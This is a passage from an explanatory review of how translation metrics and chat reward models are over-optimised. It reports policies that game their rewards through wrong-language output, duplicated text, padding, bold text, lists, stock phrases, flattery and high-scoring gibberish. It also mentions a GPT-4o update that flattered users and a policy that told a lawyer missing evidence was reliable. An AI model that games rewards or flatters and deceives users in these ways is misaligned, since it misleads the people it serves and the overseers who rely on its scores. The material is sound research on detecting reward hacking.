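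BLEURT can also fail in English, though less dramatically than with the hotel review. When they trained a German-to-English system on a smaller version of BLEURT, its translations of long sentences became more repetitive as the score rose. Only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, and BLEURT gave repetitive translations of long sentences about the same average score as clean ones (42.7 against 42.3).

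The hotel review probably has more than one of these causes. Human raters probably rarely saw a garbled hotel review offered as a translation of something unrelated, so BLEURT was most likely scoring a kind of mismatch that its training data didn't cover. The corpus then made this text the easiest for the system to find.

### Training on current metrics

These experiments are several years old, and both used small translation systems. Current work trains large language models on stronger metrics. Some of these metrics score a translation by comparing it with the source instead of a reference translation. They are useful for languages with few human translations, but easier to fool in some ways.

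In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual model, on the scores of MetricX-24, one of the best metrics of translation quality. Training raised the share of answers in the wrong language from 8% to 92%. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. When the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08.

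A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference and reads all its inputs as one string of text, so it treated the second copy as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. The small model repeated its translation in 100% of cases, while the larger models Liu and colleagues trained never did.

Adding a check that the output was in the right language reduced the wrong-language rate to 4%, but the translations became too long. For translation out of the main test languages, a word-overlap score dropped from 15.7 before training to 12.4, while xCOMET, another neural metric, rose from 65.7 to 70.8. A further check, on whether the words of the source and the translation correspond, brought the length close to that of human translations. Human annotators then preferred the trained model to the original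 in 51% of English-to-Kannada cases and called 39% ties. The metric that had ruined one model thus helped improve another once separate checks caught the errors it missed.

Unlike the hotel review, most of these outputs still depend on the source sentence. The Korean translation, for example, is about gymnastics. The same trick repeats across sentences but the outputs differ, so a search for duplicate outputs would miss it.

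### Choosing among candidates

Another option is to leave the translation system unchanged and use a metric to pick its best output. A common method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates a pool of candidates, the metric scores each one using the others as references, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied what happens when researchers optimize translations with a metric and then evaluate them with the same metric or a related one. They called the problem metric interference. When they used COMET to pick the best of 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of more than one point normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and chrF, which counts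 shared character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

About a third of the sentences accounted for this disagreement. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for 63% of all the sentences. The figure was just over 70% when Pombal and colleagues compared a larger model with a smaller one without using a metric to select translations. So most of the translations looked normal, and a minority had COMET gains that chrF didn't support.

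Evaluating with a different neural metric doesn't reliably solve the problem. When BLEURT picked the candidates, COMET scores for individual sentences were also distorted, though less. LLM judges showed the same pattern. Selecting outputs with Prometheus 2 raised the rating it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5 but lowered their COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

MBR decoding may be especially exposed because COMET relies so heavily on the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) found that swapping in an unrelated reference lowered COMET scores about ten times as much as swapping in an unrelated source. The references in MBR decoding are the system's own candidates, so a translation with a mistake that most of them share can still score well.

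The effect was large enough to change a public competition. At WMT24, the 2024 round of the field's main annual contest, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. A year later, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic results might favour systems that use such reranking, and said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation.

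Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores by using other metrics to predict what COMET would have given without interference. Across all the WMT24 comparisons involving the affected system, the corrected scores agreed with human rankings no better than plain COMET (0.828 for both, where 1 is perfect). The correction helped slightly among the strongest systems, and a version that used only reference-based metrics from other models reached 0.866.

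None of this means that choosing by metric makes translations worse. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) had four bilingual annotators rate English-to-Japanese translations with and without selection from 1,024 candidates:

| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
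| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection helped at every model size, and the largest model's selected translations scored 73.5, slightly above the human references. The annotators rated only 50 passages per model, so small differences mean little, but the smaller models' gains are much too large to dismiss. BLEU and chrF++ moved in the opposite direction in this experiment, so a drop in word overlap, like the one under COMET selection, isn't by itself evidence of worse translations.

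How candidates are compared may also matter. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates with each other in a round-robin vote, and reports that this agrees with human judgement much better than standard selection by metric.

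## Longer answers, lists and stock phrases

The answers that score highest with a chat reward model are often harder to fault than a hotel review given as the translation of an unrelated sentence. Many are long, neatly formatted and polite, and a person reading one on its own might well call it good. People do like some of these features, so it takes an experiment to tell how much of a high score comes from an answer's form rather than its content.

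### Splitting a reward gain by length

Researchers have known since OpenAI's summarisation project that RLHF makes outputs longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain comes from length, using three public datasets. WebGPT has questions with paragraph-length answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences taken from users' votes. RLCD has conversations with pairs of replies from a language model that was told to make one better and one worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then trained a policy against it with PPO. All the models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

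They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after PPO. If answers in band $b$ averaged $r_b$ before training and $r'_b$ after it, and the band holds $n_b$ answers from the two policies together, the gain that length doesn't explain is

$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\,(r'_b - r_b)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer answers, which already scored higher before training. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of a policy's answers are short and score 0, and 20% are long and score 1, for an average of 0.2. After training, 20% are short and score 0.1, and 80% are long and score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average rose by 0.7, but answers of any given length improved by only 0.1, so the shift to longer answers accounts for the other 0.6, or 86% of the gain.

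| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

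On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length, but answers of a given length scored barely higher than before. The Stack results differ partly because the starting answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

The 2.0% figure is less reliable than it looks, because WebGPT answers grew so much that few length bands contained answers from both policies, which are needed to measure a change within a band. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on two of the three datasets.

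### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained policies on a formula,

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer is exactly $L$ tokens long (156 for WebGPT) and ignores what the answer says. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the results with the starting policy's answers. As the table shows, training on length did about as well as training on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts per dataset, gaps of one or two points are within the noise.

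Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may have a length bias, but that can't fully explain the results. When they drew eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting policy and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens, so training had changed more than the length. They guess that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Consistent with this, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens without the penalty, and the win rate fell to 53%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models, which did no better than a token counter, than against the longer answers.

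The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the reward model was confidently wrong. This suggests that length may also strongly affect the highest scores, although the analysis covered training pairs and not the outputs of optimised policies.

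Reward models don't always give longer answers higher scores. Singhal and colleagues trained one for harmlessness whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. Training with PPO against it didn't make the answers longer, though they eventually began to look strange in other ways.

These are 2023 results from small models, but bias toward length is still a common complaint. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it first among five style biases, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tries to correct for length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

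### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are sometimes longer because they contain more information. In one of Singhal and colleagues' samples, a WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and also went through the other options.

Another prompt was the question of why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy's answer was several times longer and arguably worse. It made much the same point, then added discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and medication, and ended with the conclusion that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

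The length bands don't distinguish these two cases. Both answers moved into a longer band, so both count towards the part of the gain attributed to length. The method is good at showing that a policy hasn't learned to write better answers of the same length, but it doesn't measure improvements that require a longer answer. When reward does rise within a band, another superficial feature, such as a list, could be the cause.

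### Editing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to take an answer, change one feature, and score both versions. *SteerRM* (2026) defines the effect of Markdown formatting this way, as

$$\Delta(x) = f(x, y^{md}) - f(x, y^{pl})$$

where $f$ is the reward model and the two answers to prompt $x$ have the same content, one with Markdown and one in plain text. Any benefit from the content cancels out, so a difference in score has to come from the formatting.

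In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested six features. For each one, they paired 200 answers that contained the feature with versions that had it removed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win. A scorer that ignored the feature would give 50%. "Affirmative" means an agreeable tone, such as opening with "Sure".

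| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

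Bold text helped with all five scorers. Otherwise they disagree widely. For example, an emoji nearly always helps with Skywork-Critic but nearly always hurts with FsfairX. A developer therefore can't assume that biases found in one reward model apply to another. They may not even apply to a corrected version of the same model. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training to remove other biases, and it favors lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

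Formatting can also reverse a comparison. GPT-4 ranked answer A below answer B on a question about the length of a building's shadow, but above it once A had bold headings and terms. Both answers correctly gave about 148.5 metres, so this example doesn't show formatting making a wrong answer beat a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings of their edited pairs, so we can't tell from their table whether people would have made the same choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did collect human ratings for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features in four reward models, with 100 prompts per feature and three human judgements of each pair.

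The pairs come from a procedure in *RATE* (2024). A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as grammar or tone, so the procedure compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, which hasn't been through that process.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
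|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The objection holds for lists. People preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models scored it higher, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. This supports a reward model that favours a list over a paragraph, but it doesn't show that people want a list in every reply.

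The length result goes the other way, with a gap of 26 points that is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 100. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they didn't favour jargon but failed to mark it down as people did. They also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two raters choosing jargon at those rates, with no relation between their choices, would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices predicted people's no better than chance.

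Although the reward models chose flattering answers nearly as often as people did, they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. The three LLM judges in the study (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) were more clearly biased, choosing the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

### Where edited pairs fail

Edited pairs can differ in more than the feature being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate added length with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version specifies jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and replaces "cardiovascular health" with "cardiovascular system functionality", so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. Their example of vagueness has a similar problem. The vague answer, about research on clarifying questions, is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization"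 and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is ordinary prose. A reward model that favours structure might score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

The instruction for adding length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Following it exactly produces padding, which people naturally dislike, so we can infer little from the result about longer answers that people or models write in the ordinary way. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. People can prefer longer answers on average and still dislike padding, so a reward model that learns only the average will overrate padded answers.

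The comparison with human judgments has limits too. People often disagreed about length, and the three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge. All four reward models learned from the same dataset of comparisons, so their shared biases may partly come from it.

A more important limitation for studying the highest-scoring outputs is that these pairs start from ordinary answers and add only one amount of a feature. They don't show whether a tenth bullet point raises the score as much as the first, or whether the best of 1,000 answers scored highest because of its formatting. To find out, researchers would have to make the same edits to the top-scoring answers.

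### From a mild preference to a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. Reward models seem to learn a slight tendency in the labels as a general rule and apply it where people wouldn't.

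A reward model can learn such a rule from few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. That is at most about 500 pairs, similar to the 500 mislabelled grids in the Sudoku experiment. The same caution applies, because the researchers had removed any examples that might have contradicted the rule.

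Training a policy then amplifies the preference. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both added biases to train policies in several ways. Policies used more bold text and lists when training repeatedly sampled and scored new answers, as PPO does, than when it used one fixed batch. Adding a list is easier than improving an explanation, and each round of sampling is another chance for training to reinforce lists. Even the cleaned reward model, whose training data contained neither format, led a policy to use more of both. That policy already used them heavily, and the reward model still slightly preferred bold text.

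### Stock openings

Some policies settle on particular words as well as a format. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in situations where the honest answer reveals something awkward, such as a data breach. They mainly studied deception, but also looked for signs that the policies were exploiting the reward model. They had GPT-4o rate batches of outputs from 0 to 1 for odd text and for repeated structure. Batches expose words that recur suspiciously often across answers, such as "Certainly", which would look normal in a single answer.

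The Llama policies had mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing by asking if the user wanted more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later turned to "However". One answer reported that a factory employed children under 14, then added that there was a maintenance plan for the following week. This model's overall rating was 0.30, and the smallest Llama model's was 0.25. Larger models mostly had lower ratings, though the trend was noisy for Qwen.

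Many of the "Unfortunately" answers were truthful. The smallest Llama model, by contrast, used its polite formulas around false statements, in one case assuring a lawyer that all the evidence was reliable when a document had gone missing. A stock phrase is therefore a sign that training has found something that earns high rewards, but it doesn't mean the answer is wrong. "Unfortunately" may earn them because honest answers in this dataset usually deliver bad news, so the word goes with the kind of answer that the labels often favoured. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it a stylistic shortcut that earns high rewards whatever the content. Scoring the same answers with the word deleted would test that claim directly.

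Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the policies close to their starting point, limiting the KL divergence to about 0.15, partly to avoid this kind of exploitation.

### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the cause of a verbal habit, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses.

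OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The outputs differed in more than those words, so the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Mentioning goblins could have started as a fair sign of the right style and become a habit because it kept appearing in highly rewarded answers.

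During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which rewarded outputs go into later training data and make the next model more likely to use the same words. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creature words.

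A reward can also favour an overall style of answering, which is harder to find by searching for words. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It describes this as an early assessment and reports no experiment that tests the new reward's effect separately.

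The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results and began withdrawing it three days later.

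## Single words and gibberish at the top of the ranking

Edited answers and trained policies both start from text that a person might plausibly write, so they show what a reward model scores highly within that range. Researchers have looked outside it by running searches that don't require the answer to be readable. When answers were one token long, the highest-scoring ones were mostly sensible words. A search that allowed up to 2,048 tokens found gibberish that scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

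### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues chose ten open reward models from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nine came from the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Each was built from a language model in Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever "in one word", so a single token could be a complete answer. But the models' vocabularies also include word fragments, pieces of code, emoji, runs of blank space and control markers, so a meaningless token could also rank first.

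Mostly it didn't. A version of "love" came first with eight of the ten reward models, and in seven of those cases it was in capitals. "LIFE" and "freedom" won the other two. The table gives the first six different answers for five of the models, ignoring capitals and spacing:

| Reward model | Highest-scoring answers, in order |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | love, life, joy, connection, bliss, peace |
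| GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination, inspiration |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | love, an end-of-text marker, subjective, life, exists, .Nullable |

"Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It is an odd answer that a person might still give, but the last row has stranger ones. GRM-Llama3-8B gave its second-highest score to a control marker that ends a text, which is close to no answer, and the row also includes ".Nullable", a piece of program code. At least four of this model's top twenty tokens are code or control markers.

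All ten score distributions are positively skewed, so most tokens score low and a few score far higher, though the skewness ranges from 0.07 (almost symmetric) to 1.76. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, the average token scored −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. "LOVE", a perfectly good answer, scored about 4.6, or seven standard deviations above average. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of that many would be about four to five standard deviations above average. The lowest-scoring tokens, which were slurs and words for sexual violence, were only about three standard deviations below average.

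### Answers that suit either question

Christian and colleagues also asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Many words that scored well on one question scored badly on the other, as they should if a score measured only how well a word answers the question. But a large group scored badly on both questions, and a small group scored well on both.

The small group includes "sonder", as well as "depends", "impossible" and other non-committal replies. These non-committal replies are defensible answers to both questions, but they earn a good score largely regardless of the prompt. They are a much milder case of the same problem as the hotel review that BLEURT scored highly as a translation of anything. "Sonder" is harder to defend, since it isn't in any obvious sense the worst thing ever.

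Subtracting a word's score on the "worst" question from its score on the "best" question removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on the question. For GRM-Llama3-8B, "Subjective", "EXISTS" and "UNKNOWN" then drop out of the top twenty, and pizza, laughter, bacon, tacos and kittens take their place. This reward model had therefore learned what people enjoy, but its raw scores also included a bonus for certain words regardless of the question.

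Common words get one such bonus. Using a list of English word frequencies, Christian and colleagues found that more frequent words scored significantly higher with eight of the ten reward models on the "greatest" question and with seven on the "worst" question. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the first result but not the second. After they controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained with five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the underlying language model, which was originally trained to predict likely words. The effect is a tendency across thousands of words, though, and "felicity" and "sonder" still reached the top.

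### Love or freedom

GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B have the same developer, but one ranks "love" highest and the other "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) traces this difference to the language models they were built on.

They scored the same ten reward models on 54 variants of the question, half positive and half negative. To classify the answers, they used a word list from psychology that separates agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") from communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "family"). On the positive questions, reward models that started from Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those that started from Gemma. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion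 words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

The language models have the same leaning before preference training. Among its likely answers, Llama 3.2 ranks agency words higher than Gemma 2 does, and communion words lower. To check that the preference data weren't responsible, the researchers trained their own reward models from both language models on identical comparisons. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In these experiments, around 100,000 comparisons were needed to bring the two close together. GRM models trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a large gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

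"Love" and "freedom" are both acceptable answers, so this isn't a failure like the hotel review. But when several answers are acceptable, the highest-scoring one may depend on which language model the developer started from and not on anything the labellers said.

### How the rankings compare with people's

Christian and colleagues took a human ranking from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. Because many of the items are longer than one word, the reward models scored them as answers to a slightly different question, about the greatest "thing, person, or concept".

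The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. Take every pair of items and let $C$ be the number that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. Between people and reward models, τ averaged 0.29, which means agreement on about 65% of pairs. Between two different reward models it averaged 0.55, or about 78%.

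Agreement was weaker near the top. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, which means the rankings put just under 60% of pairs in the same order. Agreement is usually lower within a narrow part of a ranking because the items there are close together, but a search for the highest score depends on this part.

The winners differed too. EloEverything's users ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. Five reward models put "Unconditional love" first. "Compassion", "Imagination" and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, each came first with one model. GRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked an end-of-text marker second in the one-word test, put "Sports bra" first, so some of the strangest results in the study come from a single model. It was 17th on the leaderboard at the time, ahead of three of the other nine.

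We can't treat all of the disagreement as error by the reward models. The site's users chose to be there, saw a picture of each item and answered a vaguer question. Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users, so we don't know how well two groups of users would agree. Some gaps are still hard to defend. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Terms for other minorities also came near the bottom of the one-word rankings. The researchers suggest that the reward models learned to give these words low scores because they appear mostly in rejected or unsafe answers in the training data.

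### Longer strings from the same reward model

Christian and colleagues ran their step-by-step search for longer answers on GRM-Gemma2-2B. For the "greatest thing" question, the search found "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which scored 9.0, and "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.4.

Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown. "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, so the asterisks added about 4.5 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this reward model predicts that 99% of people would prefer the bolded word. The studies of formatting in chat answers had shown that bold text raises the scores of ordinary answers. Here it added more than three standard deviations of the single-token scores to an answer that was already at the top. This result covers only one word on one small reward model.

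The researchers dropped "in one word" from the question to get longer strings. For the best thing ever, the highest-scoring answer they print is "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.7. Another search started from a sensible reply saying there is no objectively best thing. Its result, which scored 9.3, kept that idea in broken form and ended with "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". For the worst thing ever, one string scored 7.5. It opens with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!"

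These strings are ungrammatical but on topic. They mention love, or that the answer is subjective, and add bold text, exclamation marks, good wishes, claims of expertise and praise for the answer. Many of the other strings also contain emoji. Nearly every piece would look familiar in a chatbot's reply. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring strings instead, they found meaningless program code that scored around −16, whether the question was about the best or the worst thing.

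### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The gibberish experiments of Zhang and colleagues, from April 2026, allowed a much wider search. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark that Christian and colleagues used. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score. The language model did not have to produce readable text, because there was no KL penalty and the score was its only feedback. They ran two versions and tested each on 100 new prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

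| Answers | Average score | Answers that beat GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first version | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | +43.8 | 100% |

The second version scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

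In the second version, the trained model produced top-scoring nonsense nearly every time. The lowest of the eight scores for a prompt averaged +42.8 and the highest +44.5, so a few unusually high scores don't account for the averages.

Zhang and colleagues print two examples for this reward model. For a prompt asking for the worst thing about being a graduate student, the output is scraps of English, Czech and other languages, in which *všechno* (Czech for "everything") and placeholder markers keep recurring. It scored +36.5, against +28.8 for GPT-5's answer. For a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the output repeats programming names such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and foreign words. It scored +43.8, against +30.6. Neither output contains anything a reader could take for an answer, whereas OpenAI's over-optimised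 summaries kept the gist of the post and Christian and colleagues' strings stayed on topic.

The attack also worked on a sister reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B language model. The two versions averaged +16.9 and +14.8, compared with +8.1 for GPT-5 and −7.9 for random tokens. Their outputs outscored GPT-5's answer 97.9% and 92.9% of the time, but the margins could be small. One string of Turkish, Chinese and code fragments scored +15.6, while GPT-5's answer to the same prompt scored +14.4. GPT-5's answer to another prompt scored +18.5, more than the gibberish averaged. The raw score alone would therefore not be enough to identify nonsense answers on this reward model.

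### Cutting the strings short

Because the strings are repetitive, each fragment might add a little to the score. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took answers from the first version of the attack on the Llama-based reward model, cut them off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left.

The average score rose unevenly with length. It was negative for the shortest pieces and fluctuated at modest positive values for longer ones. At 1,792 tokens it was still only about +7, well below GPT-5's average. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised it to more than +30.

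Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extreme score depends on length. But cutting a string short also removes its ending, and this test can't separate the two effects. The last 256 tokens might score high alone, or only when the other 1,792 come before them. Scoring them alone, or moving them to the front of the string, would help settle this. A simpler reason for the shorter pieces' low scores is that training rewarded only whole answers, so nothing pushed the beginnings to score well by themselves.

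Whatever causes the jump, it shows that high scores on this kind of text can be fragile, since removing an eighth of the string lowers the score by more than 20 points.

### Why random nonsense scores low

Random tokens average −3.4, although a reward model can give gibberish +43.8. The average is low partly because reward models start out as language models, which have learned much about how text differs from noise. The one-word ranking for GRM-Llama3.2-3B fits this explanation, since fragments of program code fill most of its bottom places.

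Random strings also differ little from one another in score. For the Llama-based model, the highest and lowest of eight random strings were 1.8 points apart on average. If the scores are roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. GPT-5's average is more than thirty standard deviations away, so drawing more random strings would not realistically reach it.

A simplified model suggests why a search does so much better. Suppose each of $n$ tokens raises or lowers the score by a small amount $\delta$. In a random string these changes mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. A search can choose tokens that all raise the score, for a total of $n\delta$. With 2,048 tokens, that total is about 45 times as large as for a typical random string. The real reward model can't work exactly like this, because the score would then have risen steadily in the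 truncation test, so each token's effect evidently depends on the other tokens. Still, the cancelling would explain why random strings all score about the same.

Scores for unsearched nonsense vary. At the start of the second version's training, the remapped text averaged −18.2, far below random tokens. Average scores for unreadable text therefore ranged from −18 to +44, with GPT-5's careful answers in between. The training comparisons probably do little to constrain the scores of unreadable text in either direction.

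In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined the area around such strings for process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of a finished answer. They searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems, then altered those tokens slightly and scored the results. Around random tokens, scores were low and scattered. Around the tokens found for a small Skywork model, high scores covered a wide area, which by their measure was 2.2 times as large as for random tokens. Random draws almost never land in such a region, but once a search gets near one, small steps can keep it there.

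### Length, readability and effort

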